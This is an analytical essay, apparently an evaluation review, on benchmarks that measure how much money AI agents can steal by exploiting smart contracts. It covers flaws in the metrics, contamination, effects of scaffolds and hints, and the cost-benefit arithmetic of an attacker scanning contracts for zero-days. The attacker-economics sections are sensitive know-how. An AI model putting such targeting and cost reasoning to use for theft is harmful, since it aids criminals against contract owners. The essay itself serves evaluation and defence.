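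Each model beats its predecessor on both revenue and ratio, which supports the claim that newer models can steal more. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the two measures rose by similar factors, 2.7 for revenue and 2.5 for the ratio. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, revenue rose by a factor of 2.3, but the unrounded ratio rose by only 0.4 percentage points, which over 200 cases is equivalent to fully draining less than one additional contract.

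A change that small could easily be chance. If most cases score close to 0 or 1, an average of 43% over 200 cases has a standard error of about 3.5 points. GPT-5.5 may have gained one or two rich contracts and lost a few small ones, which would leave the average where it was. Or it may have taken more than the original thieves did on some contracts, which would be a real gain in skill. The ratio would not show this excess because it is capped at 100%, but Huang and colleagues mention no cap on the dollar total. Without results for each contract, it isn't possible to tell how much each explanation contributed.

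In their breakdown by difficulty, GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.4 on the cases labelled easy (39.8% against 40.0%) but about three percentage points better on both the medium and the hard ones. The extra money it found might have come from those harder cases. The labels are an unreliable guide to difficulty, though, because GPT-5.5 scored higher on medium cases (50.5%) than on easy ones.

The cheaper models show more clearly how little the two measures agree among the strongest models. GLM-5.1 took $35.0 million with a ratio of 0.25, $9.7 million more than GPT-5.4 took with a ratio of 0.43. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both had a ratio of 0.37, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million and Opus 4.6 took $24.2 million. Among the four weakest of the ten models, dollars and ratio give the same order. Dollars therefore separate weak models from strong ones well enough, but the order among strong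 models depends on which of them happened to exploit the richest contracts.

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, the dollar figure rose 6.2-fold and the ratio rose 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio accounts for half of the dollar growth.

Some of these results may also come from models recalling attacks in their training data. Opus 4.7 averaged 44.9% on attacks from before 2025 and 38.8% on those from 2025 or later. Huang and colleagues assume that the later attacks happened after every model's training cutoff. But Cheng and colleagues tested a group of models that includes Opus 4.7, and they put the latest cutoff in that group at the start of 2026. Some models' training data may therefore include accounts of the 2025 attacks too.

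### The ceiling

Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts from 2026, so s in the formula is already 1 for each of them, and only a higher extraction ratio can still raise their revenue.

Judging by FPC, later models may have little room to earn more. Opus 4.5 took 76% of what the real thief took, so a later model that matched the thief would earn 31% more, or 0.4 of a doubling. At the trend's rate of one doubling every 0.7 months, that increase would take little more than a week. An agent could earn more than the thief only if the thief left money behind.

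Huang and colleagues also found that agents often took the full amount soon after an exploit first worked. The agents typically spent many steps earning nothing, made a small test theft, and then scaled it up within a few more steps. If that is typical, a model that has exploited all the targets has already taken most of the money. GPT-5's 24% on FPC is an exception.

Two models at the ceiling can earn the same revenue even if one succeeds on every attempt and the other on one attempt in eight. Testers can still tell them apart by allowing only one attempt or less time. The best average ratio on CyberChainBench is only 44%, so a model could still more than double it before reaching the cap.

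### Whether rich contracts should count

Xiao and colleagues concede that a few outliers dominate their total. They still give the total priority because attackers care about how much money an agent can extract, not how many bugs it exploits or how difficult they are.

Real theft is just as uneven, which is a good reason not to discard the rich contracts as noise. In Huang and colleagues' full collection, one attack took $513 million of the $1.1 billion total, so a measure that dropped it would miss nearly half of the money. An average ratio is also flawed, because it gives a theft of a few hundred dollars the same weight as that attack. Attackers can see how much a contract holds before they choose a target, so a model that can break into rich contracts deserves more concern than one that can only break into nearly empty ones.

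The reply doesn't justify the growth rate. An insurer has to count a rare, catastrophic flood in its losses, but one such flood doesn't show that floods are doubling. Similarly, $35 million can be a fair estimate of what Mythos Preview would have stolen from those 12 contracts, even if the 0.7-month doubling time mostly reflects Truebit.

The balances of contracts exploited in the past are also the wrong weights for estimating future harm. The $26.4 million that Truebit lost in January 2026, for example, is no longer there to steal. A thief with a newer model will face other contracts with other balances, so only the model's ability to break into contracts and drain them carries over from the test.

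## What a comparison between releases must hold constant

A newer model can take more money from the same contracts because it is better at exploiting them, but also because its training data described the attacks or because the testers gave it better tools, more attempts or a clearer hint. EVMbench, the benchmark from OpenAI and Paradigm, provides good evidence of how much these conditions matter, since outside researchers have checked its answers and rerun its tasks. Its exploit scores are percentages, but anything that helps a model exploit one more contract would raise a dollar score too.

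### How EVMbench works

Most of EVMbench's vulnerabilities come from Code4rena, which runs contests where independent auditors compete to find flaws in a project's code. A few come from a security review of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. In the detection task, an agent reads a project's code and writes a report, and a second model checks whether the report includes the flaws that human auditors found. In the patching task, the agent edits the code so that an attack on the flaw fails while the project's own tests still pass. In the exploit task, the agent attacks contracts on a local test chain, and the test software replays its transactions to see how much money moved. According to *EVMbench*, Paradigm's account of the project (Yukseloglu, 2026), each task has a worked solution to prove that it is solvable.

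EVMbench's exploit task has only 24 vulnerabilities, compared with 120 for detection and 45 for patching, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* reported that at the launch in February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72.2% on the exploit task and GPT-5, about six months older, scored 31.9%. Each vulnerability is worth about four percentage points. The 40-point rise is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck, but a lead of five or ten points could come from one or two vulnerabilities.

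OpenAI's announcement now gives slightly different figures: 117 vulnerabilities instead of 120, and scores of 71.0% and 33.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell while GPT-5's rose, which makes sense if the exploit task lost one vulnerability:

GPT-5: 7.67 / 24 = 31.9%, and 7.67 / 23 = 33.3%

GPT-5.3-Codex: 17.33 / 24 = 72.2%, and 16.33 / 23 = 71.0%

Apparently, GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited the missing vulnerability and GPT-5 had not. Removing it cut the lead from 40.3 to 37.7 points. The announcement gives no reason for the change.

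An outside audit may have prompted the drop in the total number of vulnerabilities. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset two weeks after the launch and judged at least four of the high-severity vulnerabilities invalid, all in the Tempo tasks. One relied on a subtraction going below zero and wrapping round to a huge number, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. The vulnerabilities removed can't exactly match those OpenZeppelin disputed, because it disputed at least four and the total fell by three.

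Invalid vulnerabilities in the answer key mostly distort the detection score. An agent loses a point for correctly leaving one out of its report and gains a point for wrongly including it. In the exploit task, an attack on one should fail for every model.

### Leaked answers

Code4rena publishes its contest reports, and most of those in EVMbench date from 2024 and 2025. OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, so both models had probably seen many of the reports. EVMbench turns off web access during the test, but this can't remove what a model learned in training. Peng and colleagues count roughly 36 of the 40 audited projects as older than August 2025, though they concede they have no direct evidence of memorization.

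Later models usually have later training cutoffs. A vulnerability published in spring 2025 is not in the training data of a model whose cutoff is in 2024, but a model whose cutoff is in August 2025 may have been trained on it. Scores on a fixed set of old targets can therefore rise with each release even if the models get no better at finding flaws.

OpenZeppelin checked the newest part of EVMbench, the audits from after August 2025, for invalid vulnerabilities because models were least likely to have memorized those audits. It found errors in the answer key for this part, which should be the best guard against leaks.

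CyberChainBench gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Huang and colleagues compared models' scores on 455 attacks from before 2025 with their scores on 86 later ones. On detection, which requires naming the type of flaw and the function that contains it, Opus 4.7 fell from 36.3% on the older attacks to 20.9% on the newer ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39.1% to 26.7%. Opus 4.7's exploitation score fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8%.

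Huang and colleagues think detection scores drop more than exploit scores because a public account of an attack usually names the flaw, while an exploit still requires new working code. Remembering the flaw also doesn't help agents in the exploit task, because the testers tell every agent what it is. SCONE-bench agents aren't told the flaw, so leaked answers could help them more than the six-point drop suggests.

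The drop in detection is about three standard errors, but the drop in exploitation is less than one. Opus 4.7's overall exploit average of 42.3% implies that about 86 of the 200 exploit cases are recent, which is too few to measure a six-point difference reliably. Recent contracts may also be harder to attack for reasons unrelated to training data. But the comparison understates the effect of leaks if some of the models' training data also included accounts of attacks from early 2025.

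If leaks raised the amount taken from every old contract in proportion to the exploit scores, they would inflate the dollar total by 16%, or about a fifth of a doubling. That is far too little to explain the sixfold rise in simulated revenue from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. However, leaks are probably uneven. A theft of $500 million attracts many more articles than one of $50,000, so models are more likely to remember attacks on contracts that held more money. Remembering a single such attack could inflate SCONE-bench's total of $550.1 million over all 405 contracts much more than its success rate.

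### Scaffolds and reasoning effort

EVMbench mostly ran each model in its own developer's scaffold, so a high score could reflect a good model or a good scaffold. Peng and colleagues reran the detection task with 26 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much text a model may generate while thinking). They tested three models in both the developer's scaffold and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold. The models scored higher in OpenCode in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Opus 4.5, for example, scored 30.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 35.8% in OpenCode.

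Five points is enough to move a model several places up the ranking, but some releases differ by much more. Opus 4.6 scored 47.5% in Claude Code, almost 17 points above Opus 4.5 in the same scaffold.

Reasoning effort had a larger effect on the exploit task. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex at four settings, always in OpenAI's Codex scaffold:

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gap |
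|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 37.5% | 41.7% | 4.2 points |
| Medium | 16.7% | 49.7% | 33.0 points |
| High | 23.6% | 41.4% | 17.8 points |
| Extra high | 29.2% | 45.8% | 16.6 points |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better at every effort setting, which is decent evidence that it is the stronger model. But its lead varies from 4 to 33 points. Some of that variation must be chance, since each figure comes from a single run on 24 vulnerabilities. A tester who ran both models only at medium effort would report a large improvement between releases, while one who used only low effort would report hardly any.

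The highest score in these runs was 49.7%, compared with the 72.2% that GPT-5.3-Codex scored at the launch on the same tasks and with the same scaffold. This 22.5-point gap is more than half of the reported gain since GPT-5. Peng and colleagues accessed the models through a reseller, OpenRouter, and acknowledge that it may not have served exactly the same models as the developers do. Time limits may also have ended some runs early. Whatever the cause, we can't safely compare a launch score from one laboratory with a later score from another.

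The rerun also changed which model came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the exploit task with 61.1%, more than double the 29.2% of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and Opus rose from 36.1% to 58.3% between the same two generations. Google's exploitation score fell from 45.8% with Gemini 3 Pro to 32.0% with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though its detection score rose from 16.7% to 35.0%. A chart of one developer's models could therefore show a steep rise or a fall, depending on the developer.

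Putting every model in the same scaffold can put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to use other tools. Cheng and colleagues describe two exploit benchmarks for ordinary software. ExploitBench uses an identical scaffold for every model, and ExploitGym uses the one that each developer recommends. An identical scaffold is better for isolating the model's effect on the results, while the recommended one is closer to what a buyer of the model would use. Running both would show how much the choice of scaffold changes the results.

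### Attempts and money

Extra attempts help weak models more than strong ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight, while a model with a 50% chance per attempt has a 99.6% chance. Best@8 therefore shrinks a fivefold difference in reliability to less than twofold. The gain from extra attempts is usually smaller than this because a model that misunderstands a contract may misunderstand it every time. Still, giving the newer model more attempts than the older one would bias the comparison in its favour.

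The same number of attempts can still cost very different amounts with different models. In CyberChainBench's exploit test, GPT-5.2 cost $0.34 per case and GPT-5.4 cost $3.27. GPT-5.4's average extraction ratio was about 2.5 times as high, but one run of it cost as much as nine runs of GPT-5.2. Nine runs would probably have narrowed the gap on the easy cases, but they might not have closed it overall, since GPT-5.2 scored zero on the hard ones. Newer models don't always cost more. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.4's ratio at $2.39 per case.

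### Hints and other help

Hints raised agents' scores in EVMbench by more than a new release usually does. According to Peng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 62.5% on the exploit task without hints, 76.4% when told which mechanism was broken, and 95.8% with further hints about the grading. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that hints also raised the patching score from 39% to 94%. Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3-Codex, without hints, added only about ten points to the exploit score.

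EVMbench concludes that finding a flaw is the main obstacle and exploiting it is comparatively easy. Peng and colleagues dispute this, because agents in their test on 22 recent incidents found up to 65% of the flaws but exploited none. Each agent had six hours per incident. Most spent the time reading code and checking balances without settling on a plan, and others gave up after repeated failed transactions or couldn't combine the necessary steps.

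The two tests contradict each other less directly than this suggests. EVMbench uses a clean test chain and flaws from audit contests, so its exploits may be simpler to write than a real theft. The incidents also required an agent to deal with live market conditions and other projects' contracts. A result of zero out of 22 is also consistent with some ability, because an agent that succeeds on 10% of such incidents would still fail on all 22 about one time in ten.

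In tests based on real attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts from after its cutoff on SCONE-bench, while the newer Opus 4.6 exploited none of the 22 incidents in the test by Peng and colleagues. The newer model is unlikely to have been that much worse. The targets were different, but agents on SCONE-bench also had 1,000,000 native tokens, a program for finding the best swaps and eight attempts. If that help accounts for most of the difference, it had a larger effect than any single model release in these tests.

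BlockSec, the security firm behind the rerun, and OpenZeppelin both have a stake in the answer. In The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), BlockSec's co-founder Yajin Zhou presents the 0% result as a reason to keep human auditors. OpenAI also has a stake, because it sells the model that scored highest on EVMbench. Peng and colleagues published their scripts and data, so others can check the failures without having to trust anyone's motives.

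### Changed targets

Testers can avoid leaks by replacing old targets with new ones, but the totals then also depend on how much money the new contracts hold, as with SCONE-bench's two editions. Testers therefore have to run the older models on the new contracts too, as Cheng and colleagues did when they tested a year's worth of Anthropic models on the same 12 targets.

A model can change while keeping the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the disagreement over Mythos Preview to people discussing a version older than the April 2026 one. It also points to benchmarks on which the leading models already scored close to the maximum, which hid a large difference in exploit skill. A useful comparison therefore has to record the exact model version and include targets that the best model still fails on.

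### Why past thefts are a biased sample

SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench contain only contracts that attackers have already exploited, so every contract an agent is tested on has a flaw to find. Xiao and colleagues' test on contracts with no known flaws shows how much this selection matters. They started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain over six months in 2025, and kept only actively traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available to trade against. The agents exploited two of the 2,849 contracts that remained.

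| | Past thefts after the cutoff | Contracts with no known flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts tested | 34 | 2,849 |
| Contracts exploited | 19 (55.9%) | 2 (0.07%) |
| Simulated revenue | $4.6 million | $3,694 |
| Revenue per contract tested | About $135,000 | About $1.30 |

The success rate was about 800 times higher on the past thefts than on the other contracts, and the revenue per contract was about 100,000 times higher. The comparison isn't exact, since agents had eight attempts at each past theft and only one at each of the other contracts, many of which held little money. But the gap shows why revenue on past thefts is almost useless for estimating what an agent would earn from contracts chosen without knowing whether they can be exploited.

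The selection of test cases can also understate the danger. Past thefts are mostly attacks that human thieves found, so flaws that only an AI agent would notice are missing. Nearly all of CyberChainBench's attacks fit into a single transaction, which excludes schemes that unfold over hours or days. OpenAI warns of the opposite bias in EVMbench, whose contest code has often received less scrutiny than the most widely used contracts.

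The bias may also change over time. If thieves start using AI agents to choose targets, lists of new thefts will contain more contracts that AI agents can exploit. Even an old model's success rate would then rise with each new set. But if owners use the same agents to repair easy flaws first, the remaining thefts will become harder.

### Data that would show the trend

A convincing series would add new incidents every month and rerun the older models on them whenever a new model comes out. Each comparison would use only attacks from after the newest model's cutoff. There seem to be enough incidents for this, since Peng and colleagues found 22 suitable ones within about three weeks. Thirty new targets a month would provide 180 in half a year, compared with 12 in SCONE-bench's second edition.

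Every model would get the same budget per target and the same information, starting funds and time limit. Testers could run each model in both a common scaffold and its developer's recommended one, and publish the first-attempt success rate alongside the best result. At $3 per run, eight attempts at 30 targets by ten models would cost a modest $7,200 a month. Keeping access to old models may be harder, because developers retire them.

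The testers would publish the result of every attempt on every target, including the amount taken and the amount the real thief took. Readers could then leave out the richest contract and see whether the trend remains, or check whether a model's gains come from breaking into more contracts or from draining the same ones more fully. An independent group would test models from several developers. A rise across most developers' successive models would be much stronger evidence than a rise across one developer's.

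The series would also need a control group of contracts that nobody is known to have attacked, matched to the exploited ones by age, blockchain and balance. This would be the most expensive part because the group would have to include many thousands of contracts. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found, 1,000 would yield less than one exploit on average. Any successful exploit would be a real zero-day, so the testers would have to withhold the details until the funds were safe. In the 2025 test, the researchers couldn't reach the developers of either vulnerable contract.

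The control group would help to separate two kinds of progress. If newer models steal more from contracts that were robbed in the past but find no more flaws in the control group, they are mainly getting better at attacks that human thieves already carry out. If the number of exploits per thousand control contracts rises with each release, thieves could use newer models to reach money they have so far missed.

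## What it costs to find a profitable exploit

The benchmarks supply a list of vulnerable contracts, but a thief looking for new targets has to find them and pay for every search that finds nothing. Xiao and colleagues say this is why they can't use SCONE-bench to calculate an attacker's profit.

Nearly all of the cost comes from searching for a contract that can be exploited. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Gervais and Zhou (2025) tested an agent called A1 on 36 contracts that attackers had already exploited. Using OpenAI's o3-pro, A1 wrote a working exploit in 39 of 72 runs, at an average of $3.59 per run, or about $6.60 per success. When Xiao and colleagues ran GPT-5 on contracts with no known flaws, each run cost less, but each success cost $1,738 because so few runs succeeded.

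### The October 2025 scan

Four filters reduced the contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April 1 and October 1, 2025 to the 2,849 that Xiao and colleagues scanned:

| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| None | 9,437,874 |
| Follows ERC-20, the usual standard for tokens | 73,542 |
| Traded at least once in September | 39,000 |
| Has published source code | 23,500 |
| Has at least $1,000 available to trade against | 2,849 |

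Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found the same two zero-days. The scan with GPT-5, the cheaper model, cost $3,476, which is $1.22 per run or $1,738 per zero-day. Each zero-day brought in $1,847 on average, for an average profit of $109, a return of about 6%.

The first flaw was in a token that pays its holders a share of every transaction. The developers added a function to estimate these rewards but forgot to make it read-only, so using it also gave the user extra tokens. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with the crypto security group SEAL, an anonymous white-hat, a hacker who works to protect owners, recovered the funds.

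The second flaw was in a service for launching tokens. If a token's creator had not named anyone to receive its trading fees, the contract failed to check who was withdrawing them. A real attacker used this flaw four days later to take about $1,000.

Each find cost $1,738 on average, and only the first flaw was worth more than that. It accounted for $2,500 of the $3,694 total, which leaves about $1,200 for the second in simulation, slightly more than the real thief got. Gizmodo called the results on new flaws "much less impressive" than those on past thefts. That seems fair, since the scan's small profit depended on one find.

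### The break-even value of a find

If each run costs c and a share p of runs succeeds, an attacker needs 1/p runs per find on average. The search breaks even when the average find is worth:

V = c / p

In the GPT-5 scan, p was 2 in 2,849, or about 0.07%:

V = $1.22 / (2 / 2,849) ≈ $1,738

A better model raises p, while a cheaper one lowers c:

| Scan | Cost per run | Runs per find | Break-even value |
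|---|---|---|---|
| As the researchers ran it | $1.22 | 1,425 | $1,738 |
| Twice as many successes | $1.22 | 712 | $869 |
| Runs cost 22% less | $0.95 | 1,425 | $1,356 |
| Both changes | $0.95 | 712 | $678 |

Doubling the number of successes would bring the average cost of a find low enough to make even a $1,000 find profitable, but the 22% price cut alone would not. All of these figures are uncertain because they are based on only two finds. A 95% confidence interval for the original scan's break-even value runs from about $480 to about $14,000.

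The break-even value matters when a thief is deciding which contracts to search. Once the thief has found a flaw, the money for the search is already spent, so even a $50 theft is a gain. But the thief can see how much money a contract exposes before paying for a run, and can skip those that expose too little.

The last filter in the scan removed about 20,650 contracts with less than $1,000 available to trade against. Scanning them at $1.22 each would have cost about $25,000. At the same success rate, GPT-5 would have found 14 or 15 flaws, most of them probably worth less than $1,000, so the search would have lost at least roughly $10,000. Flaws worth $1,000 each would cover the cost of the search at that success rate only if scanning a contract cost 70 cents or less.

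Total theft can therefore grow even if the largest theft does not. Suppose ten contracts have flaws worth $100,000 each and 1,000 others have flaws worth $1,000 each. At a break-even value of $1,738, thieves search only the first group and take at most $1 million. If the cost of a run halves, the break-even value falls to $869 and the second group becomes worth searching too. Thieves can then take up to $2 million, but the largest single theft is still $100,000.

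Small targets may add little to the total stolen. The median theft in the collection that Huang and colleagues built was $49,000, so the smaller half of the 539 attacks with a known profit made at most about $13 million, roughly 1% of the total. Small thefts are probably more common than this suggests, because few people write up a $1,000 loss. Still, unless the collection misses a huge number of them, cheaper searches for small targets would add many victims but little money.

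### Whether searches are getting cheaper

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost per find to fall sharply. They point out that attackers could use patterns in a contract's code and deployment history to skip contracts that are unlikely to be exploitable, and call their own costs a rough upper bound. That bound is plausible for model fees, but it leaves out wages. A filter also helps only if it keeps the vulnerable contracts. Removing half of the 2,849 contracts would have halved the cost per find if both flaws stayed in, but left it unchanged if one of them dropped out.

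The researchers also measured how many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, each successful exploit took. They compared four generations of Claude models, ending with Opus 4.5. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, in just under six months, the median fell by 70.2% according to their text and 65.8% according to their chart caption. They don't explain the difference. One number could be the fall in the median and the other the median of the falls on individual contracts, or one could be left over from an earlier draft. The difference matters little in practice, because a 70.2% fall gives an attacker 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same number of tokens, and a 65.8% fall gives 2.9 times as many.

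The reported average fall of 22% per generation appears to be the total fall of 65.8% divided by the three steps between four generations. This understates the average, because each fall applies to a smaller number than the one before. Three falls of 22% would total only 53%, while a total of 65.8% requires a fall of about 30% per generation.

A larger problem is that these figures cover only successful runs. In the GPT-5 scan, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, and these failed runs accounted for almost the entire cost. A newer model might need only a third of its predecessor's tokens to write an exploit but spend just as long on a contract with no flaw. The 22% saving in the break-even table therefore assumes that failed runs get cheaper too, which the researchers did not measure.

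Token counts are also a poor guide to cost, because prices per token differ so much between models. In the exploit test on CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 used 22% more input tokens than DeepSeek V4 Pro and almost four times as many output tokens, but cost 12 times as much per case.

| Model | Cost per case | Average extraction ratio | Cost divided by ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.37 | 36.6% | $1.01 |
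| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 43.7% | $5.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | $10.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | $73.86 |

These costs cover only exploiting a flaw the agent already knows about, so they understate the cost of finding one. The fees would hardly matter to a thief with a list of vulnerable contracts. Running all 200 cases cost about $74 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $478 with GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 took $12.7 million more than DeepSeek.

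Price matters much more in a search. At these prices, running DeepSeek V4 Pro on 2,849 contracts would cost about $1,050, and running GPT-5.5 would cost about $6,800. DeepSeek V4 Pro would have the lower break-even value even if it found only a sixth as many flaws. The cheapest way to find small targets may therefore be to use a model well behind the frontier, although a stronger model could be worth its price for flaws the cheaper one never finds.

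A thief could also search in two steps, with a cheap first pass to flag suspicious contracts and then a more careful check of those. *V2E* (Zhang, 2026) describes a tool for the second step, which tests whether a suspected flaw allows a profitable exploit. On average, the tool took 17.5 minutes and cost $0.71 per suspected flaw, including $0.53 for revising the test exploit. In CyberChainBench's detection task, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.05 per case but identified only 22.6% of the flaws. Every contract in that task has a flaw, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the thief would have to check.

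### Searches with newer models

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the October 2025 scan with a newer model. Cheng and colleagues tested newer models only on past thefts and gave no costs for those runs. How p changes between generations is therefore unknown, although the break-even value depends on p as much as on price.

The success rate, p, can be very low even on vulnerable targets, as the 110 failed attempts in the test by Peng and colleagues show. If p is zero, the search loses money no matter how cheap the runs are or how valuable an exploit would be.

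According to Finance.ua's *Експерти*, Taylor Hornby, a security engineer at Shielded Labs, found a critical flaw in the Zcash blockchain using an auditing agent built on a later model, Claude Opus 4.8. The flaw was about four years old and could have let an attacker secretly create counterfeit coins in one of the network's main private pools. Developers have since fixed it. We can't estimate p from this one find without knowing how many searches found nothing, but it suggests that newer models can find valuable flaws that people have missed for years.

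### Attackers' and defenders' break-even points

Gervais and Zhou used A1 to compare a thief with a defender who searches other people's contracts for bug bounties. Both use the same agent at a cost c per scan, and each has an even chance of reaching a flaw first. If a share ρ of contracts is exploitable, the expected payoffs per scan are:

Attacker: ρV/2 − c

Defender: ρbV/2 − c

Here V is the value of the exploit and b is the share of it that the owner pays as a bounty. With c = $3, ρ = 0.1% and b = 10%, the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000 and the defender when V is $60,000. The attacker's formula is the same as V = c/p, where p is half of ρ because a rival finds the exploit first half the time.

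These 2025 break-even points are probably too low for o3-pro. Gervais and Zhou give $3 as the 95th percentile of its cost per scan, but elsewhere in the paper they report an average of $3.59. They also assume that every scan of a vulnerable contract succeeds, while o3-pro succeeded in only 54% of runs. Correcting both raises the break-even points to about $13,000 and $133,000.

The tenfold gap remains after these corrections because it comes entirely from the 10% bounty. For the same reason, cheaper or better models would lower both break-even points without narrowing the gap. Gervais and Zhou conclude that either bounties must approach the full value of the exploit or defenders' costs must fall tenfold.

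Their argument applies to outsiders who hunt for bounties, but not to owners. An owner who scans a contract before releasing it has no rival and protects the contract's full value. At Gervais and Zhou's original numbers, scanning pays once a flaw is worth $3,000, half the attacker's break-even point, assuming that the scan would find the flaw and that any exploitable flaw would eventually lead to a theft. The owner also has to scan only one contract instead of thousands. Owners who never scan their contracts, or who can't change them after release, still depend on outsiders.

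In a separate estimate, Gervais and Zhou limit revenue to $20,000 per exploit and add $3 of overhead to each scan. They write that o3-pro stays profitable when 0.1% of contracts are exploitable, even if the search starts 30 days late, but the caption of their chart gives 0.6% for the same delay. The caption's figure is more believable because, in their simulation, o3-pro had only a 21% chance of succeeding in time after a delay of just seven days. With 0.1% of contracts exploitable, expected revenue would then be at most $4.20 per scan, which is less than the average model fee plus the overhead.

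### What reduces a thief's profit

Competition can easily eliminate a profit as small as the one in the October scan. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found the same flaws, so two thieves using different models would each have paid for a search and competed for the same money. If each won half of it on average, the one using GPT-5 would have spent $3,476 to earn $1,847.

Arriving late has a similar effect. Gervais and Zhou compared A1's running times with how long flaws had stayed open in 19 past attacks. They estimated that o3-pro had a 46.5% chance of producing an exploit before the real attacker struck if it started immediately, and a 21% chance if it started after a week. Thieves also compete with white-hats. If a white-hat had rescued the funds behind the larger flaw before the thief acted, the thief would have had about $1,200 to cover the $3,476 bill.

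A thief can get less for stolen tokens when little money is available to trade against them (thin liquidity), and the simulated revenue already reflects this limit. If the agents had found the larger flaw in June, when it could have yielded nearly $19,000, they would have made a profit of almost $17,000 instead of $218 for the same search cost.

Stolen coins are also easy to trace on a public blockchain, so a thief may have to pay to launder them. If the thief keeps a share k of the takings, the break-even value rises to c/(pk). Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Gervais and Zhou include this cost. The October scan's profit was 5.9% of its revenue, so losing 6% of revenue to laundering would have turned that profit into a loss.

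More searches wouldn't necessarily help, because suitable targets are limited. The 2,849 contracts had accumulated over six months, or about 475 a month. At GPT-5's success rate, the agent would find one new exploit every three months. Rescanning the old contracts would mostly turn up flaws the agent had missed by chance.

A better model could make old contracts worth searching again. Finance.ua reports that CertiK saw attackers return to old and even closed crypto projects in the first half of 2026, and that CertiK thinks improved automated tools probably made this easier. If so, thefts could surge after a new model is released, as attackers search the existing contracts again, and then slow to a rate that depends on how many vulnerable contracts developers add.

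## Whether the trend extends to ordinary software

Most software that criminals could attack does not involve blockchains. If AI models' ability to make money by attacking browsers, operating systems and company networks grew as fast as simulated revenue does on SCONE-bench, potential losses would soon far exceed the value held in smart contracts. Xiao and colleagues suggest something close to this when they call their results a lower bound on the economic impact of AI cyber capabilities in general.

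### What follows from a lower bound

If AI agents can take $4.6 million from smart contracts, they can take at least that much from all software combined. The argument given for this lower bound is that exploiting smart contracts and exploiting other software require similar skills, but the bound would hold even if agents had no skills beyond smart contracts. Shared skills matter for the stronger claims that the full amount is much larger and that it grows at a similar rate.

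A lower bound based on smart contracts can grow much faster than the total. Suppose agents could steal $1 million from smart contracts and $500 million through all other software. If a year later they could steal $100 million from smart contracts but still only $500 million elsewhere, the lower bound would have grown 100-fold and the total by about 20%. The total could also grow faster than the lower bound, for instance if smart contract owners fixed their code while everyone else did nothing.

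The skills that Xiao and colleagues list include tracing the paths a program can take, checking what happens at extreme values and using tools over long tasks. These surely help against a browser too. But *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) stresses a further skill, working out how a running program arranges its data in memory. Operating systems shuffle that arrangement to frustrate attackers, a defence that smart contracts lack.

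The benchmarks give mixed evidence on how well skill at exploiting smart contracts carries over to ordinary software. Claude Mythos Preview led on SCONE-bench and on both of the main exploit benchmarks for ordinary software. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model besides Mythos Preview to exploit the rich contract Truebit, but on ExploitGym it exploited seven flaws, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged a flaw unexploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so its lower score may be due more to stopping early than to a lack of skill.

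### From a break-in to money

When an exploit of a smart contract succeeds, the attacker has the money. An exploit of V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, gives the attacker something like control of one browser tab, as Cheng and colleagues put it. The attacker may then have to break out of the browser, move through a company's network without being noticed, and find something to sell or hold to ransom. A simple model of the expected takings from one attack is:

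Takings = P(exploit works) × P(reaches something valuable) × P(avoids detection) × P(victim pays) × payment

With invented numbers:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × $400,000 = $10,000

A new model whose exploits always worked would double this to $20,000. Better exploits alone couldn't raise the takings further, because the remaining factors depend on things like the company's monitoring and backups.

Lee and Brumley (2026) name two stages that the tests in *ExploitBench* leave out. One is turning a demonstration into a usable attack that evades security software and keeps its access. The other is making the exploit work when the attacker doesn't know exactly which version the target runs. They warn against reading their scores as success rates for real attacks.

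Reliability matters because a real attacker may get only one try. In one case, Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for a V8 flaw whose publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the same approach and dismissed it as too complex.

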